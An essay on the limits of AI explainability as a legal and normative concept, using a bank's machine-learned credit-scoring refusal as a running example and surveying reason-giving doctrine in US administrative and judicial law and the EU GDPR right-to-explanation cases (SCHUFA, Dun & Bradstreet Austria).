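# The limits of explainability in AI as a legal and normative concept

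## Automated decisions and the demand that they be explained

An automated decision is a decision about a person made by software or based mainly on its output. Banks, employers and public agencies make many of them, and a growing number of laws give the people concerned a right to an explanation. In the field of explainable AI (XAI), computer scientists have developed methods that produce what they call explanations. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether these methods provide what the laws require. The disagreement matters because the law usually requires an explanation so that somebody can check the decision and, if it was wrong, hold the decision-maker accountable.

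Lending is the standard example. A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank feeds her application form and her record at a credit reference agency into a machine-learning model, which produces a score. The score falls below the bank's threshold, so the bank refuses the loan. If she asks why, "Your score was too low" would be true but useless. She may want to know what lowered the score, whether the data about her were correct, or whether the bank should have counted a particular fact against her. These questions do not all have the same kind of answer.

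Lenders have long used software in this way, but how much of the decision they leave to it is changing. Barr (2025), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, recalled a 1997 speech in which an earlier governor, Susan Phillips, noted the use of AI in consumer loan underwriting. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 firms jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. The firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI, but full autonomy in only 2%. Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, reported research in which 76% of banks expected AI to become autonomous in decisions of this sort, though two of the three organisations behind the research, SAS and Microsoft, sell AI software. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI score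 business borrowers and draft the loan memo, often without updating their own rules. A loan officer would ordinarily use that memo to record the grounds for a decision.

### How a learned model reaches a score

In an old-fashioned scorecard, an analyst decides how many points an applicant gains for each year in a job and loses for a missed payment. Anyone with a little training can follow the sum. With a learned model, an algorithm finds the formula instead. The bank collects records of what it knew about past borrowers when they applied and whether they later repaid. The algorithm searches for a formula that would have predicted repayment well, and the bank relies on the same patterns holding for new applicants.

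The commonest type of model among the firms in the Bank of England survey was gradient boosting, with 32% of all reported uses. It works by correcting its own errors many times over. The algorithm starts with one guess for everybody, taken from the overall rate of default, and compares the guess with what each past borrower actually did. It then builds a small decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions (is income below a certain figure? did the applicant open a new account in the past six months?) that sorts borrowers into groups with similar errors and gives each group a correction. It adds a fraction of that correction to the guess, works out the errors that remain, and builds another tree to deal with those. After perhaps several hundred rounds it stops. For an applicant with data $x$ the result is

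$$F(x) = F_0 + \eta\,[h_1(x) + h_2(x) + \dots + h_M(x)]$$

where $F_0$ is the starting guess, $h_m(x)$ is the correction that tree number $m$ gives her, $\eta$ is the fraction and $M$ is the number of trees. A standard formula, $p = 1/(1+e^{-F(x)})$, converts the total into an estimated probability that she will default. The higher the probability, the lower her score.

The bank's engineers can recompute her score exactly. They also know what data went in, what the algorithm was trying to predict and how often it was wrong on past cases. But they may be unable to say why she got the score she did. Income might appear in a hundred of the trees, with a different cut-off each time and alongside different conditions, so that a modest income could lower the score a lot in one combination and hardly at all in another. No person chose those combinations. The algorithm kept each tree because it reduced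 the error on past borrowers, and it recorded no other reason. The complete answer to her question is therefore a sum of several hundred terms, which nobody can grasp as a reason. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even people who are competent to understand a model in principle may be unable to do so in practice, because it has too many connections and weights for a human to examine. This is even more true of large neural networks, which can have billions of weights.

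Some parts of the refusal are straightforward. Someone at the bank chose the threshold, and someone decided that the model should predict default rather than, say, whether the loan would help the borrower. These are ordinary business decisions, and the people who made them presumably had reasons. An explanation of the score alone would leave out both the decisions and the reasons.

### Where the opacity comes from

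People call such a model a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it works. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell argued that this opacity has at least three sources. The first is secrecy, where a company or state agency withholds how the system works to protect itself or to conceal something. The second is what she called technical illiteracy, meaning that most people cannot read code. The third is the form and scale of the model. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, calls this third source "cognitive mismatch", meaning that the mathematics of optimising over very many variables at once does not match the way people reason or the concepts they use.

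*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends Burrell's scheme from algorithms to the institutions that govern AI. It keeps her idea that different forms of opacity call for different remedies. An explanation is only one remedy, and it suits some forms of opacity much better than others.

Better explanation methods help least with secrecy. If the bank will not reveal its model, the applicant needs a law or a court order that compels disclosure. Secrecy may also prevent the bank itself from understanding the model. A third of the uses of AI in the Bank of England survey came from outside suppliers. Some 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, against 34% that claimed complete understanding, and the survey attributes this largely to third-party models. In such a case the deployer (the organisation that uses the system to decide) cannot explain a refusal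 partly because the provider that built the system has not told it enough. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) considers how a company might explain its decisions without revealing its trade secrets. This is only a partial solution, because an applicant who never sees the model has to take the company's word that the explanation matches it.

Technical illiteracy is the easiest barrier to overcome. If the bank used a scorecard and gave the applicant the program code, a page of plain English could cover everything in it, or an adviser could read the code and explain it to her.

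It is harder to judge whether explanations can address the mismatch between model and mind. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that giving a system the capacity to produce explanations can address both this kind of opacity and illiteracy. That seems only partly right. The scorecard has a short plain-language equivalent, but the several hundred trees do not, so any short account of them must leave things out. The same paper acknowledges this problem with one popular strategy, replacing the model with a simpler imitation. The imitation becomes easier to understand as it becomes less exact, which the paper warns could cause trouble where legal liability is at stake. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, also lists inaccuracy, instability and the risk of misleading explanations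 among the limits of current techniques. An explanation can make a complex model less opaque, but it raises the question of faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation matches what the model actually did.

### Transparency, interpretability, explainability and accountability

Writers on the subject use these four words loosely, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that explainability has no commonly agreed definition. The following senses at least distinguish them.

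Transparency is the availability of information about a system, including whether an organisation uses it, what data go into it, and how its makers built and tested it. Interpretability is a property of the model. A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a trained person to follow directly from input to output, as with the short scorecard. Explainability is a looser property. A system is explainable if someone can account for its outputs in terms a person understands, either by reading the model or by probing it afterwards with a separate procedure. Accountability is a duty to answer for a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It falls on people and organisations, and work on the model cannot create it.

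The loan example shows that a system can have one of these properties without another. If the bank published all its trees, the system would be highly transparent but no more interpretable. If it used a ten-line scorecard and kept it secret, the model would be interpretable, but the applicant would still know nothing about it. A bank that keeps its boosted trees but sends her a letter naming the inputs that most lowered her score has achieved some explainability without interpretability. If she has no appeal, regulator or court to take the letter to, the bank is not accountable to her, however good its explanation. A bank could also be accountable without being able to explain its decisions. Under strict liability, a party that causes an injury must pay for it whether or not it acted wrongly, so, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, its explanation of why it acted is irrelevant to whether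 it is liable. A legislature could in principle treat wrongful refusals this way, which would make banks answerable for models that nobody can explain.

The US standards institute NIST makes a similar separation in its framework for managing AI risks. It lists "accountable and transparent" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI and "explainable and interpretable" as another, and adds that accountability and transparency also concern a system's external setting. Practice in UK finance fits the distinction fairly well. Of the firms already using AI in the Bank of England survey, 84% had named an accountable person for their AI framework and 81% used some explanation method, but only about a third claimed to understand their AI completely. These figures are self-reported. An accountable person in this sense answers to the board and perhaps to a regulator, and a refused applicant may never learn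 that person's name.

### How the demand reached the law

Engineers wanted explanations from AI systems long before legislators did. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections, worked through hundreds of if-then rules. A user could ask how it had reached a conclusion, and the program would display the rules it had applied. When a conclusion was wrong, this helped the researchers find the faulty rule.

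The limits of this approach became clear when people tried to use the rules for teaching. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* traces much of the later interest in explainable expert systems to William Clancey, who in 1983 questioned whether rules like MYCIN's suited that purpose. One of his examples was a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule left out the reason, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth, so a student could see which rule the program had applied without learning why anyone should accept it. The student could still ask the person who wrote the rule, but the trees in the bank's model have no such author to ask.

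As machine learning spread in the 2010s, researchers returned to the subject, often, as before, to check whether a model relied on spurious patterns. Bank supervisors had separately raised a related concern. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote a 2001 warning from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, that a "black box" which bank staff do not understand well gives no confidence in the way a bank rates its borrowers. That warning was about what the bank's own staff understood. The ethics codes of the late 2010s extended the concern to the people affected by an outcome. The AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 ask for information easy enough for those people to understand how the system reached the outcome.

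Laws called for explanations before the codes did. American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and the preamble to the European Union's 2016 data protection regulation refers to an explanation of the decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 included a right to explanation in a binding article. One of the newest statutes takes effect in Colorado on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that it will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used in denying them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. These duties are closer to transparency than to explanation, since a list of data does not show the applicant which items counted against her.

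Each of these steps changed who was asking for the explanation, and a good answer for one person may not be a good answer for another. An engineer can test a rough explanation by altering the inputs or retraining the model and seeing whether the fault goes away, so an explanation that usually points to the right place is useful. The refused applicant cannot run the model, and she gets only one explanation of one decision, from the party whose decision she doubts.

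### What the explanation has to achieve

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, reviewed the situations in which American law demands explanations from human decision-makers. They concluded that the person asking typically wants to know whether and how certain inputs affected the outcome. On their account, an adequate explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. A rejected loan applicant might ask whether her income was a main factor, whether she would have got the loan on a higher one, or why a neighbour with the same income was successful. A computer can investigate all of these by running the model again on altered data. The group therefore judged that such explanations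 should generally be feasible, if sometimes onerous, and recommended holding AI systems for the present to a standard similar to the one people face. They also pointed out that people are notoriously bad at reporting why they decided as they did, so a loan officer's stated reasons are not fully reliable either.

They did not think that every decision calls for an explanation, because explanations take time and effort. They argued that society tends to demand one when the decision affects someone else, when there is some value in knowing that it was mistaken, and when there is some reason to suspect a mistake. The loan decision meets the first two conditions, but the third is harder for the applicant to meet. She might suspect a mistake if she knew that the bank had never checked her credit report, or that it had lent to someone just like her. But she sees only her own refusal, and without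 an explanation she may have no reason to suspect one.

The group's definition of "explanation" raises a more basic difficulty. They write that people who want a decision explained generally mean the "reasons or justifications" for it, but they then define an explanation as a human-interpretable description of the process that led from the inputs to the conclusion. For many purposes the difference is harmless. But suppose an explanation method established beyond doubt that a recent change of address had led the bank to refuse the applicant's loan. She would know what had happened, but not whether the bank is allowed to hold a change of address against her, whether anyone there had ever considered that question, or who would have to correct the decision if the bank was wrong. This leaves open what an explanation must do before anyone can hold the decision-maker to account, and whether a technical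 explanation can do it.

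## What giving reasons does in law

When the law makes people answer for a decision, they usually have to give their grounds, meaning the considerations they put forward in its support. A change of address, for example, might cause a refusal without being a good ground for one. Lawyers call the practice of giving grounds reason-giving, and it is far older than automated decisions. Kochan (2026), in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving*, points out that a legal duty to give reasons is the exception in American government. Congress need not say why it passed a statute, juries need not say why they convicted, and the President mostly need not give reasons either.

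### Who has to give reasons

Government agencies have the heaviest duty to give reasons. An American agency that makes a new rule must disclose the facts and law it relied on, the alternatives it considered, and its answer to public comments that opposed its choice. Courts enforce this duty, and Kochan reports that poor reasoning is their most common ground for rejecting agency decisions, citing a count for 1985 in which it accounted for about a fifth of the cases that courts sent back. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, describe a lighter duty in the European Union, where an authority must state the decisive facts and legal points but need not answer every argument.

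For a long time, judges had no general duty to give reasons. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues link the change to the rise of appeal courts in the United States and to the influence of European human rights legislation in England and Canada. Judges may now have to explain their findings of fact as well as how they applied the law. In the United States, the practice still rests largely on custom, although federal rules require a judge who tries a civil case without a jury to state the factual findings and legal conclusions.

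Private parties must give reasons only where a particular law requires it. A doctor, for instance, must explain a proposed operation and its risks in terms the patient can understand, or the patient's consent is not valid. This duty differs from an agency's because the doctor is informing the person who will decide. American law requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. That duty is closer to an agency's because the lender has already made the decision.

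States increasingly owe reasons to one another. After the United States restricted steel imports in the early 2000s to protect its own producers, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that any country imposing such a measure, including the United States, owed a reasoned and adequate explanation.

### What the reasons are for

Legal theorists give several purposes for all this, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues sort them by who benefits.

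One purpose of giving reasons is to improve the decision. Writing them down takes time, which discourages haste, and exposes gaps that a quick impression would hide. Judges speak of a ruling that "will not write", meaning they favoured an outcome until they tried to write the argument for it. A loan officer who has to record grounds for a refusal might likewise find none in the file, or realise that their real reason is one the bank forbids. The prospect of other people reading the reasons also encourages care.

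This is plausible, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite evidence that having to explain a decision can make people's choices worse as well as better. A nervous official may follow a protocol because it is easy to defend, even where it gives a silly result. Researchers had also tested only part of the claim. Katz and Zamir (2025) observe in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that earlier studies had examined whether giving reasons protects judges from bias, but not whether it keeps them to a formal rule when the rule conflicts with fairness in the case.

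Giving reasons also respects the autonomy of the person affected by a decision, because it treats her as somebody who can weigh an argument and reject it. The administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw, whom Kochan quotes, wrote that coercion without reasons treats people as mere objects of power. On this view, a person has a claim to reasons even if she can do nothing with them, which would help explain why the highest courts publish reasons although nobody can appeal against their rulings. Some theorists add that giving reasons affirms the decision-maker's standing as a responsible agent.

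Reasons have a practical role in due process, the principle that nobody should lose important rights without notice and a fair chance to be heard. A person who does not know the grounds of a decision can hardly argue against them. An applicant who has a reason can check whether the fact behind it is true, judge whether a challenge is worth the money, and collect the right evidence. A written record also lets a reviewing judge retrace how the official got from the facts to the result. Mashaw called the right to reasons in administrative law parasitic on other rights. Without a hearing or review, the right loses most of this practical value.

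The remaining purpose of giving reasons is to strengthen the authority of the whole decision-making system, which theorists think it does in three ways. First, it makes officials accountable. Officials who have put their reasons in writing know that superiors, colleagues, courts and the press can hold them to what they wrote, and most would rather avoid a reprimand or a scandal. Second, it adds legitimacy, which leads people to feel bound by a decision even when they dislike it. People accept an outcome more readily if they can see that it was not arbitrary. Third, it guides everyone who may face a similar decision, along with their advisers and the lower courts. For example, an applicant who learns that the bank wants a year in the same job can wait a few months before applying.

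Unlike the others, legitimacy benefits the institution whether or not its decisions are good. A plausible reason may lead people to accept a bad decision. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues give most weight to the effect on the decision-maker. They conclude that reason-giving mainly serves to restrain human judgement, and so doubt that it transfers to machines.

### Why a reason commits the person who gives it

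A reason can provide guidance because it covers more cases than the decision it supports. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer made this argument in his article *Giving Reasons* (1995) and again in his book *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). If a doctor says that she prescribed a statin because the patient had high cholesterol, she implies that high cholesterol is a reason to prescribe statins to other patients too, though something else about a patient may outweigh it. Courts also give reasons that extend beyond the case before them. In a 1957 case, a boy had suffocated under a sand pile, and his parent argued that the pile was an "attractive nuisance", a hazard that landowners must guard against because it tempts children. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim by explaining why sand piles in general are not attractive nuisances.

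Schauer argues that giving a reason is therefore a little like making a promise. Other people rely on it, so the court has a presumptive duty to decide later cases the same way if they fall within the reason it gave. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it refused her because she had been in her job for only eight months. That reason also applies to everyone else who has been in a job for eight months. If her neighbour got a loan after six months in a job, she can ask what the difference was, and the bank has to find one or admit that job tenure was not really its reason. If the bank had told her only that she was refused, she would have had no stated reason to compare with her neighbour's case.

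A court's commitment to its stated reasons is not absolute. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948) the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce private agreements that barred sales of houses to people of certain races. Its stated reason was that private discrimination becomes the act of the state once a court enforces it. Applied literally, that reason would have covered every racist will and every shopkeeper who called the police to remove Black customers as trespassers, and the Court was not willing to go that far. But a court that departs from its earlier reason has to explain why, and lawyers would much rather quote a court's own words than argue against them.

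Committing to a reason also has a drawback, because the broader the reason, the more future cases the court settles without knowing their facts. A careful judge may therefore give a narrow reason, or none. Between 1986 and 2008, appeals to the US federal appeals courts rose by 110% while the number of judges rose by 15%. Schauer defends those courts' practice of issuing short opinions that aren't binding in later cases, partly because it saves time and partly because it gives the parties reasons without committing the court to them.

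### Decisions without reasons

Despite these benefits, the law does not always require reasons when the stakes are high. A jury can send someone to prison for life with a one-word verdict, and American law typically forbids jurors to explain it. In its 2006 term, the US Supreme Court received 8,922 requests for review, decided 73 cases with full opinions, and turned away nearly all the rest without giving reasons.

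For juries, other safeguards partly take the place of reasons. The judge controls what evidence the jurors hear and instructs them on the law. The jurors have to deliberate, generally until they all agree, which tests the decision from several sides before they announce it. A verdict is supposed to settle one case and set no rule for others, so it is not meant to give guidance.

There is also a logical obstacle to asking a group for its reasons. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) show that a group can sometimes vote its way to a coherent set of reasons or to a coherent set of outcomes, but not both. Suppose a claimant wins damages only if the defendant was careless and the defendant's conduct caused the injury, and three people have to decide. Their views might be these:

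| | Careless? | Caused the injury? | Damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of a group can accept each of the two reasons for awarding damages while a majority opposes awarding them. Any shared reasons the group wrote down would then contradict its verdict. Requiring a unanimous verdict removes this clash, but twelve jurors who all vote to convict may still have different reasons, and requiring them to agree on those too could deadlock many juries. The difficulty can be overcome, though, as in Spain, where jurors have to write down which evidence they relied on and why it convinced them.

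Juries convict without giving reasons, which is a problem for the argument from autonomy. If coercion without reasons denied a person's moral agency, a jury conviction would be among the worst things a state could do, and few lawyers believe that. A supporter of the argument could reply that the defendant knew the charge, heard all the evidence and had the chance to answer it, so the state showed respect through the trial and did not also need to give reasons. That reply seems fair, but accepting it means conceding that giving reasons is only one of several ways to show respect.

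For legislators, the substitute for giving reasons is accountability to voters. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that hospitals make newly qualified doctors explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but stop once the doctors have experience, because the risk of error has fallen and the doctors' time has become more valuable. Sometimes nothing takes the place of reasons because they are legally considered private. Until 1969, an American couple who wanted a divorce had to show that one of them had done something wrong. California dropped the requirement that year, and every other state eventually followed.

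Wasserman Rozen and colleagues infer from the jury that the law does not require reasons when something else constrains the decision-maker's discretion. This fits juries and doctors quite well, but it fits the Supreme Court's refusals to hear cases less well, since little restrains the Court there and it could not explain thousands of refusals a year. Such constraints do little to protect a loan applicant. She did not elect the bank, and no panel deliberated over her case. She can try another lender, but it may well consult the same credit record.

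### Reasons made up afterwards

Under the *Chenery* rule, named after a 1943 Supreme Court case, American courts may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. If the agency's lawyers think of a better reason after somebody sues, the agency cannot use it to defend the decision.

In that case the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they had bought while the company was being reorganised. It said that earlier court decisions on the duties of managers required this, but in 1943 the Supreme Court found that they did not. The Commission's lawyers argued that its experience of such reorganisations justified the result anyway. Because the Commission had not given that reason when it made its decision, the Court sent the case back. The Commission reached the same result again, this time relying on its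 experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947. Sending the case back was worthwhile even though the result did not change. If the Court had accepted the lawyers' argument in 1943, it would have been approving a judgement that the Commission had not yet made, and agencies would have learned that they could make decisions before working out their reasons.

*Chenery* deals with reasons that come too late, but a reason can also be given on time and be false, as in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. His officials at the Census Bureau predicted that it would lower the response rate among noncitizen households by 5.1%. He replied that better citizenship data were worth the risk, and that the Department of Justice had asked for them to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects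 minority voters.

The Court held that the Secretary's decision was reasonable on the evidence before him and reasonably explained, but sent it back because it did not believe the explanation. More than 12,000 pages of internal documents disclosed in the litigation showed that the Secretary began work on the question about a week after taking office, with no hint that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question and thought it was his job to "find the best rationale". The director tried two other offices, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act, before the Secretary approached the Attorney General himself. The Justice Department's letter of request drew heavily on material from Commerce staff, and the Justice Department declined the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data.

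The Court wrote that "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise." The government later dropped the citizenship question from the 2020 census. Still, the exception is narrow. The Court repeated that an agency may have unstated political motives alongside its stated reason, and that judges should examine an official's thinking only on a strong showing of bad faith. Justice Thomas, dissenting on this point with two colleagues, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted that an otherwise adequate reason was sincere. He warned that opponents of almost any policy can allege a hidden motive. But few of them will see 12,000 pages of internal documents, so most contrived reasons probably survive.

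### Whether judges' reasons are the real ones

Judges do not face this test themselves, and some people have long suspected that many would fail it. In 1929 Joseph Hutcheson, a Texas judge, wrote that judges decide by a "hunch" and look for the law afterwards. Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a federal judge, went further in 1930 and argued that the hunch often depends on the judge's politics, personality and feelings about the people in court. Both were Legal Realists. Schauer thinks few judges would now dispute that the preferred outcome comes first and the legal support second. He adds that a hunch can still follow the law, just as a baseball umpire calls a pitch without conscious thought but by rules he has absorbed.

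Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide one of four versions of a real appeal from an international tribunal. The versions differed in a weak precedent and in legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, but the rates at which the judges upheld the decision against the two defendants differed by 45 percent. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and points of policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. The experiment used only one case, with a deliberately weak precedent, and a later experiment in which judges decided which state's law governed a claim for damages found no sign that sympathy affected their rulings. Still, it is hard to read the written reasons in the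 first experiment as a report of what influenced the judges.

The usual reply is that judicial opinions are meant to justify decisions, not to report how judges reached them. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom drew this distinction in 1961. An opinion offers the best legal case for the result, and readers can assess that case whatever its origin. An appeal court can check whether the rule exists and whether the facts satisfy it, and can reverse the decision if not. A judge who has no respectable argument for a hunch must give it up or risk being overturned. Some writers also question whether judges should be fully candid. *Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman, 2008) records their arguments, including that some reticence keeps relations between judges civil and prevents needless separate opinions.

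The reply holds for decisions that nobody could defend, but it is much weaker where the law would support either outcome, as it apparently did in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment. An appeal court reading any one of those opinions would have found conventional legal argument and no mention of the defendant's character or background. The researchers detected their influence only because they could give the same case to many judges and change one thing at a time.

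## The right to an explanation in statutes and courts

A bank is a private party, so an applicant it turns down can demand an explanation only if a particular law entitles her to one. In the European Union, people looked first to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Lawyers disagreed for more than eight years about whether it contained a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in February 2025 that it did. By then the EU had written similar rights into its AI Act and its consumer credit rules, and American lenders had been giving reasons for refusals for half a century.

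### What the GDPR provides

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions began as a limit on the use of machines, not as a duty to explain. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces them to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. A 1995 EU directive widened the idea, and Article 22 of the GDPR continues it. The article gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

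The controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data (here the bank), may still let a machine decide alone if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. A bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. That list does not include an explanation, which appears only in Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble that names a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" as one of the suitable safeguards. Recitals help judges interpret an EU law but do not bind anyone by themselves.

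Articles 13 to 15 are binding but vaguer. They require the bank to tell people that it makes automated decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of those decisions for them. Article 13 applies when the bank collects data from the applicant, and Article 14 when it gets the data from someone else, such as a credit reference agency. The bank usually has to provide this information before it makes a decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the applicant ask for the same information later, including after a refusal, and the bank normally has a month to reply.

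### Whether this amounted to a right to an explanation

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman opened the debate with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016). They predicted that the GDPR would effectively let people demand an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least relate a model's inputs to its predictions. It might tell a loan applicant which inputs mattered most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend loans for minority applicants. They wrote mainly to alert machine-learning researchers, and said little about which article of the GDPR created the right.

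In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of why it reached a specific decision. They argued that only Recital 71 promised the second kind, and that it was not binding. Because the European Parliament had proposed putting this explanation in an article and the final text left it in the preamble, they thought the choice was deliberate. Articles 13 and 14 usually require the controller to inform people before any decision has been made, so the three took the "logic involved" to mean the general workings of the system. They read Article 15 the same way, because it uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which are still to come. They concluded that people had only a limited "right to be informed",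 though they thought a real right to an explanation would be desirable.

In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information must be meaningful to its recipient, who usually has no technical training, and must help her use her other rights, such as the right to contest a refusal. They also rejected the sharp line between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Most models always give the same output for the same input, so anyone who fully understands the model and has the applicant's data can work out how the model produced her result.

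That last argument is weaker than it seems, because even full knowledge of the bank's several hundred trees would not give the applicant an account she could follow. The argument from purpose is stronger, since a right to contest decisions makes little sense if people are denied the information they need to use it. The drafting history still counts against this reading, because the legislators had a clear sentence available and chose not to make it binding.

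### When a score is itself the decision

The Court of Justice had to decide who owed an explanation before it considered what one must contain. *Case C-634/21* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that compares people with others who have similar characteristics to predict whether they will repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in general terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to say which elements it had counted or how much weight each one had. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

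The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

The Court set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. As for its effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. The Court therefore held that the agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a third party "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter into a contract.

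If the Court had found that only the lender made a decision, the duty to provide information about how the score came about would have fallen on the lender, which did not have that information. The Court instead placed the duty on SCHUFA, which did. It also read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains, so an agency in SCHUFA's position may score people only if one of the exceptions applies. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law provided one.

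In the loan example, the bank calculates its own score, so it both holds the information and makes the decision. But it could try to avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer review every refusal. European regulators said in 2017 guidelines that such a review must be meaningful, and simply approving each score would not count. An officer who refuses almost everyone with a low score might also be drawing strongly on it, but the Court ruled on a score that one company had sent to another. Whether human review avoids Article 22 is important because the firms in the Bank of England's survey seldom gave AI full autonomy.

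### What the explanation must contain

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company objected that this would reveal a trade secret, but lost in court in October 2019. It had told CK little more than her score and that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

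The city council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment CK had won, decided that the company had done enough, although it had supplied nothing new since. CK went back to court, and the court appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose. The expert said CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

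The information that Dun & Bradstreet had given CK showed that she had very good credit, but the profile it had actually used led the operator to doubt that she could pay €10 a month. The Vienna court worried that any company could give a false explanation if people could not verify it.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism behind an automated decision and its result. The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The Court first considered the word "meaningful". Translations of the GDPR variously stress usefulness, relevance, importance or intelligibility, and the Court treated these senses as complementary. Its main argument was based on the purpose of the right, because people cannot properly express a view on a decision or contest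 it unless they understand the reasons for it. The Court also used Recital 71 to interpret the binding article, which largely answers the objection that the recital has no legal force of its own.

The Court was less receptive to the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot avoid its duty by pointing to the complexity of its system. It must at least make clear which of the person's data it used. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that a national court might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. In the loan example, the bank might tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been in her job for two years instead of eight months.

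This brought the law much closer to Selbst and Powles's position, but the Court used "reasons" in a limited sense. It said that people must be able to understand the reasons for a decision, but defined what they may demand as the procedure and principles by which the software reached its result. If the bank's model counted a change of address against the applicant, she could learn that it did, but the judgment does not require the bank to explain why a change of address should count.

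The ruling also gave CK less ability to check the explanation than the Vienna court had hoped. She may check her personal data under another part of Article 15, and Dun & Bradstreet must explain why its actual profile differed from what it had told her. But the Court did not adopt the expert's proposal for a list of other people's scores, or any other general method of verification. The legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš (2025) called the judgment, which came more than five years after CK first won, a Pyrrhic victory for the contestation of AI.

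National courts have started to apply the new standard. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply an explanation that met it. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) surveys recent cases, including a German court's November 2025 order that SCHUFA explain individual score calculations.

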